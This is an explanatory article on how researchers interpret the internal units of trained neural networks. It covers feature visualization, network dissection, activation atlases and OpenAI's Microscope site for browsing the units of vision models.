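# Interpreting the internal units of trained neural networks, from OpenAI's Microscope to large language models

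## What is inside a trained network, and what does interpreting it mean?

An artificial neural network is a program built from many small arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs come close to the ones its developers want. Such networks recognise objects in photographs and, in the form of large language models, write text and code. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training procedure, but not the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces.

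Interpretability is the attempt to work out a neural network's mechanisms after it has been trained. Much of the early progress came from studying image classifiers. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with pictures of what activates each internal element of several such networks. Researchers have since asked the same questions about language models with billions of weights.

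### A unit, a layer and a training run

The element in question is a unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a unit with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666

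The function here is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Nearly all of it comes from the third input. Another unit takes the same inputs but has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and it outputs zero. Most units also add a constant, the bias, which works as a threshold.

A layer is a row of units that take the same inputs, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the function at the end of each unit, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. Units between the input and the output are called "hidden".

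Training starts from random weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure that made hidden layers practical. The procedure runs the examples through the network and measures the error, which the paper defined as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. It then works backwards from the output layer to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. Modern networks still learn by refined versions of this method, called gradient descent.

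One of their demonstrations used a network small enough to interpret completely, with six on-or-off inputs and two hidden units. Its output was supposed to be on only when the input pattern was symmetrical about its middle. The weights started at random between −0.3 and 0.3. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the first hidden unit's weights were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs in mirror-image positions have opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero. The sizes of the weights on each side are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-patterns has a different sum, and only its mirror image can cancel it. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed. Any asymmetrical pattern therefore switches on one of the two units, which turns the output off.

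Training produced this solution without anyone designing it. The task specified only the inputs and outputs, so the training procedure in effect determined what the hidden units would represent.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

The error depends only on the network's outputs, so training determines what the network does, at least on the training examples, but not how it does it.

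*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the second the same layout of units but new random weights, then trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

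Since the only inputs are positions, one can also draw each hidden unit's activation as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. Changing certain single weights in that network alters a recognisable feature, such as how far the mouth opens. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight just distorts the image.

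The two networks' outputs match at every pixel, which covers their whole behaviour. No test of a language model is nearly as complete, and even here we couldn't distinguish the two networks by their outputs. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that large models may have the same internal disorder, but that is a much bigger claim, and evidence from networks that each draw one picture can't settle it.

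It can be hard to tell whether two networks use different mechanisms. One example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that small changes in settings or starting weights led networks to learn different algorithms for it, two of which they named the Clock and the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, disagree. They studied all the units that take part in each learned representation as a single geometric object, and concluded from hundreds of cases that the supposedly different networks implement the same algorithm. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Networks that differ unit by unit can still match under a coarser description, so explaining how a network works requires first choosing a level.

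*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic interpretability. Behavioural interpretability treats a model as a black box and studies it through input–output pairs from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations, and the weights that produce them, to explain how the model computes its output. Behavioural tests are fast and need few resources, and nobody proposes giving them up. But they can only show that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, because an untested input might bring it out.

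Access to a network's internals also allows experiments that black-box testing does not. In an ablation, a researcher switches a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and observes how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classifying network in which removing a single unit that responded to snow lowered accuracy on "ski resort" by 9–10%. In a second network, which generated pictures of churches, switching off twenty units removed more than half of the tree pixels.

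### Image networks and transformers

The convolutional network was the standard image classifier of the 2010s. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A filter that responds to a vertical edge therefore does so anywhere in the image. The filter's output is a map with one activation for each position, called a channel. Filters in later layers take the previous layer's channels as input. Some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use that word for a single position in the map. Because all positions share the same weights, the channel is the natural thing to interpret, and "unit" usually means a channel in an image network.

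Large language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total, which is the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

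Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token's vector separately, and they contain the hidden units that researchers usually mean when they speak of neurons in a language model. If *h* is the vector that enters an MLP layer, the vector that leaves is

*h* + W₂ σ(W₁*h* + b₁) + b₂

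Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, applied to each hidden unit separately, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Each unit has one row of W₁, which determines what activates it, and one column of W₂, which determines what it adds to the stream when active. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant that computes two weighted sums for each unit, applies the nonlinearity to one of them, and multiplies the results. The product is the unit's activation, which can be positive or negative.

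An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many MLP units have written to the stream as it has dimensions, so their outputs overlap and the stream is hard to interpret.

### Why a single unit might mean something

The activations of a layer with two units are a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. These axes form a basis, a set of directions that can be combined to build every point in exactly one way. Other bases work equally well. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees only gives the same points new coordinates. It is therefore unclear why anything meaningful should lie along a single unit's axis rather than along a direction that mixes many units.

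If layers computed only weighted sums, there would be no reason to study individual units rather than other directions in a layer's activations. One could rotate the activations, build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights, and get exactly the same outputs. With a nonlinearity such as ReLU, the rotation can change the outputs, because the function acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have sums of 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The units' own axes therefore matter to the computation in a way that other directions do not.

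*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares it to the way a processor handles bytes. Because the hardware operates on whole bytes, programs tend to keep a piece of information in a byte instead of scattering its bits around memory, which makes them easier to reverse-engineer. A privileged basis encourages meaningful units but does not guarantee them. Many units respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more features than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

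No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream, so in theory they should be arbitrary, but in practice they aren't quite. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million weights and found extreme values in some 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. The researchers then trained versions with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. The tentative explanation is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. The special coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need. MLP layers remain the better place to start reading single units in a language model.

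### What counts as mechanistic

People look inside networks for different reasons. Some want to explain a single output, such as why a classifier labeled a photograph a wolf. Attribution methods address this by scoring each pixel or word for its influence on the result. The scores show which parts of the input mattered, but not what the network did with them. Barez and colleagues also note that some of these methods are insensitive to the network's weights, which is a serious defect in an explanation of the network.

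Other researchers want to know what information is present at a given point in the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict a property such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted, but it does not show that the network uses it. Probes can even mislead about whether information is present. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that, without careful controls, many probes appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

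The most demanding aim is to reverse-engineer a network's computation to explain how it solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses.

Strictly, "mechanistic interpretability" refers to this last aim. Chris Olah coined the term, first used in public in 2020, to distinguish such work from methods that highlight influential pixels. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that people now use it for research into causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, the output of one particular research community, or the interpretability of AI in general. Barez and colleagues require the work to engage with the internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't meet the second requirement, but it does if researchers then alter the activations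 along the direction it found and the output changes as predicted. However, the formal definition later in the same survey doesn't require intervention.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter and requires explanations to be falsifiable and to cover the causal process from end to end. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already pointed out that an end-to-end requirement would exclude most early work in the field. The two conditions seem the better standard, since an intervention can show that a claim about a unit is false.

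### From 1986 to the present

Researchers were already asking what single units represent in the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted networks that devote one unit to each entity with networks that represent each entity as a pattern over many units, where each unit helps to represent many entities. The backpropagation paper of the same year showed a network learning such patterns from 100 of 104 facts about an English and an Italian family. One hidden unit mainly separated the nationalities, another encoded generation and another encoded the branch of the family, and the network got the four remaining facts right. Barez and colleagues trace the later history of this work. They date its modern period to soon after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised its filters and found edges in the early layers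 and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones. Others inspected networks that process text and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. In those years Olah and colleagues also developed feature visualization, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen unit, and in 2020 they proposed explaining image networks as circuits of connected features. From 2021 this approach was extended to transformers. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting millions of features from language models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations using a large learned dictionary.

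## How do researchers find out what a unit responds to?

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network, record one unit's activation for each, and look at the images with the highest activations. These are called the unit's dataset examples. In a convolutional network, researchers often show only the patch of each image where the unit is most active.

The top-ranked images may share a feature that isn't what activates the unit. For example, many of the top images for unit 379 in mixed3b, an early layer of the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, are clocks. Further tests showed that the unit responds to curves with a particular orientation, which the rims of clocks contain, and looking at more clocks would not have revealed this.

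The top examples also cover very little of a unit's behaviour. Unit 379 is active in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly. A unit could respond to one thing when strongly active and to another when weakly active, and the top examples would show only the first. Sampling images from the whole range of activations is safer. For unit 379, a researcher sorted more than 800 such images by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. The most negative sums, which ReLU turns into zero, came from curves facing a different way. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. Many of the remaining images seem to contain faint curves that the researcher missed.

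### Generating an image instead

Feature visualization builds an image from scratch, so it doesn't depend on what the dataset happens to contain. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed looking for the input *x*\* that gives the highest activation *a*(*x*) among all inputs of a fixed length ρ:

*x*\* = argmax *a*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Without a limit on the input vector's length, the unit's activation could rise just because the pixel values got larger. For a unit connected directly to the input, the vector that activates it most is proportional to its weights. With weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and a length of 1, that vector is about (0.32, −0.02, 0.95).

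Units in deeper layers have no such shortcut, so the program approaches the answer in small steps. It starts from random noise and follows the same procedure as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activation. Later versions usually subtract a penalty *R*(*x*) for unnatural images:

*x*\* = argmax [*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)]

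Each step is then

*x* ← *x* + η∇ₓ[*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)]

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, λ sets the weight of the penalty and η is the step size.

The activation *a*(*x*) can belong to one position or to a whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly used whole channels. The same procedure can produce a picture of an output class such as "dog". For these pictures, the paper maximised the class's score from before the network's conversion of scores into probabilities. The probability of "dog" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall, so maximising it can produce an image that shows little of a dog.

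### Removing the noise

Plain optimisation usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues related these patterns to adversarial examples, images altered in ways that people barely notice but that make a classifier answer wrongly. They couldn't fully explain the patterns but traced them partly to layers that shrink the image, either by moving a filter several pixels at a time or by pooling neighbouring values. When the program works backwards through such a layer, some pixels get larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard arrangement. Each step then adds a little of this checkerboard to the image.

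One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. A common penalty is total variation, here in its squared form:

*R*(*x*) = Σ [(*x*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (*x*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)²]

Noise gets a high penalty, but so does any sharp edge, so this can also remove details that the unit really responds to.

Before each step, the program randomly moves the image by a few pixels and slightly rotates and rescales it. This avoids noise patterns that activate the unit only when they align exactly with the filters, because such patterns lose their effect when the image moves. An ear or a patch of fur still activates the unit. In effect, the program looks for an image that activates the unit strongly on average over many slightly altered copies.

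A third technique, Fourier parametrisation, describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the individual pixels. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in ordinary photographs, so Olah and colleagues scaled the waves to match. A step of a given size then changes the coarse structure much more than the fine detail. They also corrected for the tendency of red, green and blue values to rise and fall together. The best possible image is the same in either description, but the program takes a different path towards it, and the path affects the result because the program stops while the image is still changing. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

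Most of the pictures in the 2017 article came from combining random transformations with the Fourier description. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

### Showing more than one thing

A single generated image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different. In simplified notation, the program maximises

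Σₖ *a*(*x*ₖ) − μ Σⱼ≠ₖ cos(*G*(*x*ⱼ), *G*(*x*ₖ))

where *G*(*x*) is a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions. It captures the texture of an image but not its layout. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional and smaller when they differ, and μ sets how much diversity counts.

For unit 143 in the layer mixed4a, the single image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Pushing the images to differ can create artefacts by adding unrelated objects. It also shows that some units respond to things with no obvious connection, such as the cats, foxes and cars that activate unit 55 in mixed4e.

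The main argument for generating images is that it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. For unit 379, for example, optimisation produces curves every time, even with a diversity term. But this benefit shrinks as the constraints on the image get stronger. Some researchers keep the results realistic by using a second network trained on photographs, which can make it unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the second network.

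### Varying one property at a time

Dataset examples and generated images suggest what a unit responds to, and a tuning curve measures the response. Tuning curves come from neuroscience, where researchers change one property of a stimulus in small steps and record how a cell's activity changes.

To test the curve units in InceptionV1, researchers generated thousands of simple curve drawings by computer, varying their orientation and radius. Each unit's activation peaks at one orientation and falls off on both sides, roughly in a bell shape. As one unit's response fades, another's begins, and the ten curve units in mixed3b together cover most orientations. Some drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The curve's colour made little difference. Sharp angles activated the units less than rounded shapes did, which suggests that a line with the right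 slope is not enough.

The drawings also showed, as the photographs had not, that barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good summary of what these units do overall, but it doesn't predict their activation for each image. Tuning curves also require a property that researchers can vary in a controlled way, which is easy for curves but much harder for dog fur.

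### Mapping combinations of units

Units rarely act alone, and a layer with hundreds of units has too many possible combinations to visualise them all. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) looks only at combinations that occur when the network processes real images. It compares units to letters and these combinations to words.

To make an atlas, they ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded all of a layer's activations at one random position in each. (ImageNet is the labelled collection on which the network was trained.) This gave a million vectors, each with up to several hundred entries. An algorithm called UMAP arranged them on a plane so that similar vectors tended to land close together. The researchers then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and generated an image for each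 average. If *v* is the average and *h* is the vector of activations that the generated image produces, the objective is

(*h* · *v*) × cos(*h*, *v*)ⁿ

The first factor increases with the strength of activation along *v*, and the second increases as the activation's direction gets closer to that of *v*. Each cell also has a label, the class that its average vector most supports.

In an atlas of a middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and water. Other atlases compared pairs of classes and showed some odd associations. Something like a steam locomotive appeared among the evidence for "scuba diver", apparently because the same combination of units also responded to air tanks. Another combination responded to both the red stitching on baseballs and the teeth and pink mouths of sharks.

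Carter and colleagues used these associations to make predictions. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the network assigned about two in five images to the intended class. OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the atlases with colleagues at Google, reported that adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan made the network answer "wok" 45% of the time. The best patches worked up to 93% of the time. These results are stronger evidence than the atlas itself because the predictions could have failed. But the researchers chose the examples by hand, and note that many comparisons suggest no effective patch.

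An atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled images. The layout also depends on UMAP's settings, and there is no way to match one layer's atlas with the next layer's. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two hides many connections, and averaging within a cell can hide features too.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

All these methods require a person to look at pictures and decide what they show. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated that step in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.

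Their program first records a unit's activation at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. Then it compares the marked pixels with those that carry each label. The score for unit *k* and concept *c* is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ|*M*ₖ ∩ *L*꜀| / Σ|*M*ₖ ∪ *L*꜀|

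*M*ₖ is the set of pixels that the unit marks in an image, and *L*꜀ is the set of pixels that have the label. The sums run over all images in the dataset that have labels of the relevant type.

Suppose the unit marks 5,000 pixels across these images, and 8,000 pixels are labeled "lamp". If 1,000 pixels are in both sets, the union has 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the score is 1,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.083. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04, so this one would be a lamp detector.

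The cut-off is less strict than the word "detector" suggests, since 80% of the pixels this unit marks are not part of a lamp. But a unit that marked 5,000 pixels at random would hit about 40 lamp pixels and score only 0.003. The score also depends on how common the concept is. If "sky" covered 200,000 of the pixels, no unit could score above 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.025 for it, even if every pixel it marked were sky.

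Bau and colleagues had human raters check the program's labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The raters had agreed with earlier human descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 in the first. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones in the fifth layer, compared with 37% and 82% in the first. Broden has few words for simple patterns, and a unit that responds consistently to something outside its list still gets a poor score. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted the same units by type in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They found that 36 of the 57 units in the first layer responded to colours and 114 of the 194 in the fifth responded to objects.

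A later version used a segmentation network instead of human labels and a threshold of 1% instead of 0.5%. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier. The units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched "airplane" with an overlap score of 0.09, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "runway" and "hangar". On ImageNet, a simple threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so a unit with a low overlap score can still be a fairly reliable detector.

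The snow unit whose removal lowered accuracy on "ski resort" is in the same network. Switching it off together with units for mountains, houses and trees lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 units most important to the class switched off, it fell to 53.5%, close to what guessing would give, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed.

### The rotation test

If random mixtures of units matched concepts as often as single units do, there would be little reason to study single units. Some earlier work had found no difference between the two. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation to the activations, making each new coordinate a mixture of the original units, and scored the new coordinates in the same way. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Ten units that all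 match "dog" count as one concept. Smaller rotations reduced the number of concepts by less.

The rotation made the layer harder to interpret but barely changed the network's accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts dropped in both.

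Unit axes in these networks are thus more meaningful than random directions, as expected if ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis. Olah and colleagues had a similar impression from their generated images. Random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than single units did. The test doesn't show that units are the best directions to study, because a method that searches for meaningful directions might find better ones.

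It gives another reason to distrust top examples. For a few concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction's overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

### What researchers use now

Dataset examples are still standard, although researchers now often collect them for features from sparse autoencoders instead of the network's own units. *NeuronEye* (2026), for example, shows the image patches that most strongly activate each of its sparse features and masks the rest of each image.

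The choice of cut-off remains a problem. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when strong activations are rare, most images above a threshold are only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. They propose a gradual weighting instead:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) e^(β*s*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is how common an image is among natural images, *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the weighting favours high activations. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, no other distribution is closer to that of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a two-dimensional simulation, small changes in the target also affected this distribution less than they affected a hard cut-off. To produce pictures, they use the feature's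 activation to steer a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They tested this on features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The diffusion model is also trained on images, so here too a detail in a picture may come from the generator rather than the feature.

Generating images by optimisation is also still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to middle layers and to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. But the 2017 recipe works poorly on many newer networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found that it often fills the picture with repeated fragments. They asked CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to name the class shown in pictures from two networks:

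| Images | ResNet50 | ViT-L-16 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 64.8% |

VITAL adjusts the image until activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those for a set of real images. For a unit inside the network, the real images are patches that strongly activate it. This makes the pictures much easier to recognise, but it brings back the weakness of dataset examples: a unit whose top patches all show clocks may get a picture of a clock, whether or not the clock is what activates it. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit. The CLIP scores can't show whether this works, because they measure only how recognisable a picture is. On the vision transformer, VITAL's pictures scored higher than real photographs.

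An optimised image can also be far more extreme than anything a network normally processes. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimised image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this result doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in the everyday sense.

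Sometimes, though, optimised images show a pattern that is hard to see in real examples. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) examined sparse-autoencoder features in a diffusion model. The dataset examples for feature 9984 had no visible subject in common, but the optimised images showed diagonal compositions whatever the random starting point. To confirm that diagonals activate the feature, researchers would have to measure its response to images that differ only in their diagonals, as others did with the curve units.

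## What does OpenAI's Microscope offer?

Making a picture of one unit takes minutes, but an image classifier has thousands of units. From April 2020, OpenAI's Microscope offered ready-made pictures of every significant layer and unit in a small set of vision models. Before that, readers could browse the units of InceptionV1 from layer 3a to layer 5b in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

Microscope covered eight or nine models. OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers, while InfoQ (2020) reports eight and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reports nine. VentureBeat names AlexNet, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) and ResNet v2. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) adds a second AlexNet, trained on photographs of places. The others appear to have been VGG-19,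 Inception v3, Inception v4 and an InceptionV1 trained on places, which makes eight. It is unclear what the ninth was. Together the models had hundreds of thousands of units, and the collection contained millions of images, which anyone could reuse under a Creative Commons licence.

### A location and a technique

A visitor to the site chose a location in a model and a technique. OpenAI compared the location to where one points a microscope and the technique to the lens, in an explanation quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks*.

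Microscope showed each model as a graph whose nodes were layers, with lines connecting layers that pass data to each other. Each node contained hundreds of units. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) walks through AlexNet, where selecting the layer conv5_1 brought up pictures of its units. Most techniques worked at only one level. Feature visualization, for example, applied to a unit but not to its layer. DeepDream, a method from 2015 that exaggerates whatever a network responds to in an image, usually works on a whole layer.

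Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists three views of a single unit: a feature visualization, dataset examples and a tuning curve for artificial test patterns. Having all three together helps because they can mislead in different ways. For unit 379, the generated curves would correct the impression that the clock photographs give.

### Checking a claim about cars

To illustrate the site's purpose, OpenAI gave the example of a researcher claiming that unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). The first part of each address is the layer (mixed4c or mixed4b), and the second is the unit's number within that layer.

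A reader would start with the page for 4c:447. If the claim is right, the photographs should show many kinds of car in different settings, and the generated image should contain parts of cars rather than roads or garage doors. The other two pages need the same check. If the photographs for the supposed wheel detector also included plates and clocks, "round object" would be a better description.

A reader who doubted the stored picture could make a new one with Lucid, the software library that OpenAI used to generate the pictures in Microscope. Following the sample code that KDnuggets printed, the instruction for this unit would be:

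`render.render_vis(model, "mixed4c_pre_relu:447")`

The "pre_relu" part selects the unit's sum before ReLU. The starting noise often gives a negative sum, which ReLU would turn into zero. Small changes to the pixels would then leave the output at zero, so the program could not compute which way to adjust the image.

All this tests whether the three units respond to cars, wheels and windows. It doesn't test whether the car unit is built from the other two, which depends on the weights between them. *Zoom In* (Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) links the car unit to a separate weight explorer for checking this. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* has a similar tool, where clicking on a unit shows its weights to the 50 units it is most connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. Readers can then see whether the authors picked two convenient connections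 and ignored stronger ones.

### Why OpenAI built it

Lucid was already open source when Microscope appeared, so anyone could make these pictures. The library has separate settings for what to maximise, how to represent the image (as pixels or as waves, for example) and which random shifts and rotations to apply. According to the *Lucid Modelzoo* notebook, it worked with 27 vision models by version 0.3.

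Before Microscope, examining one unit after another was tedious. Microscope cut the time needed to look at a unit from minutes to seconds. OpenAI's researchers called this quick feedback essential to discovering unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors, units that respond where a finely detailed area of an image meets a smoother one.

The site also gave each unit its own web address. OpenAI's announcement mentions five versions of InceptionV1, and a unit's number doesn't identify it unless the reader knows which version it belongs to. A link made the version clear and let readers of a paper inspect the unit for themselves. It also gave everyone the same picture to discuss. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* describes an attempt to reproduce one of Microscope's images with a short program. The result was not identical, as expected, because it depends on the starting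 noise and the settings.

The remaining reason was computing time. Interpretability research needs little computing power compared with much of machine learning, but visualising whole networks could still take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. OpenAI did this once and shared the results, so a student with a web browser could study the same units as a large laboratory.

### A few model organisms

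OpenAI compared its choice of networks to biologists' focus on a few "model organisms", such as fruit flies. When many groups study the same network, one group can build on another's description of a unit. OpenAI said the site's main value was in providing "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over the long term. Keeping the set small was also practical, because each model had peculiarities that made it hard to process.

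Researchers who study one network closely may mistake its peculiarities for general facts. Nick Cammarata, who contributed to Microscope, now thinks this happened with InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, which encouraged the view that networks in general are tangled. Cammarata has since trained a version with a more modern architecture but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the units in its last layer are easy to interpret. Readers can browse this version too. Whether the result undermines the wider theory is in dispute, but it suggests that a catalogue of older networks was a poor guide to newer ones.

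### What the pictures leave out

Microscope covered only vision models, with fixed weights and pictures made in advance. A visitor could not enter a new photograph and see how a unit responded to it. The dataset examples also came from the top of each unit's range, with the problems that brings. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) avoids this by dividing the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampling images from each. Its pictures come from Lucent, a later version of Lucid for PyTorch, the software most researchers now use.

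A catalogue of units is also limited to showing what single units respond to. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but when they looked for a "San Francisco" unit, they didn't find one. They suspected that the information was spread across units, where someone browsing them one at a time wouldn't find it.

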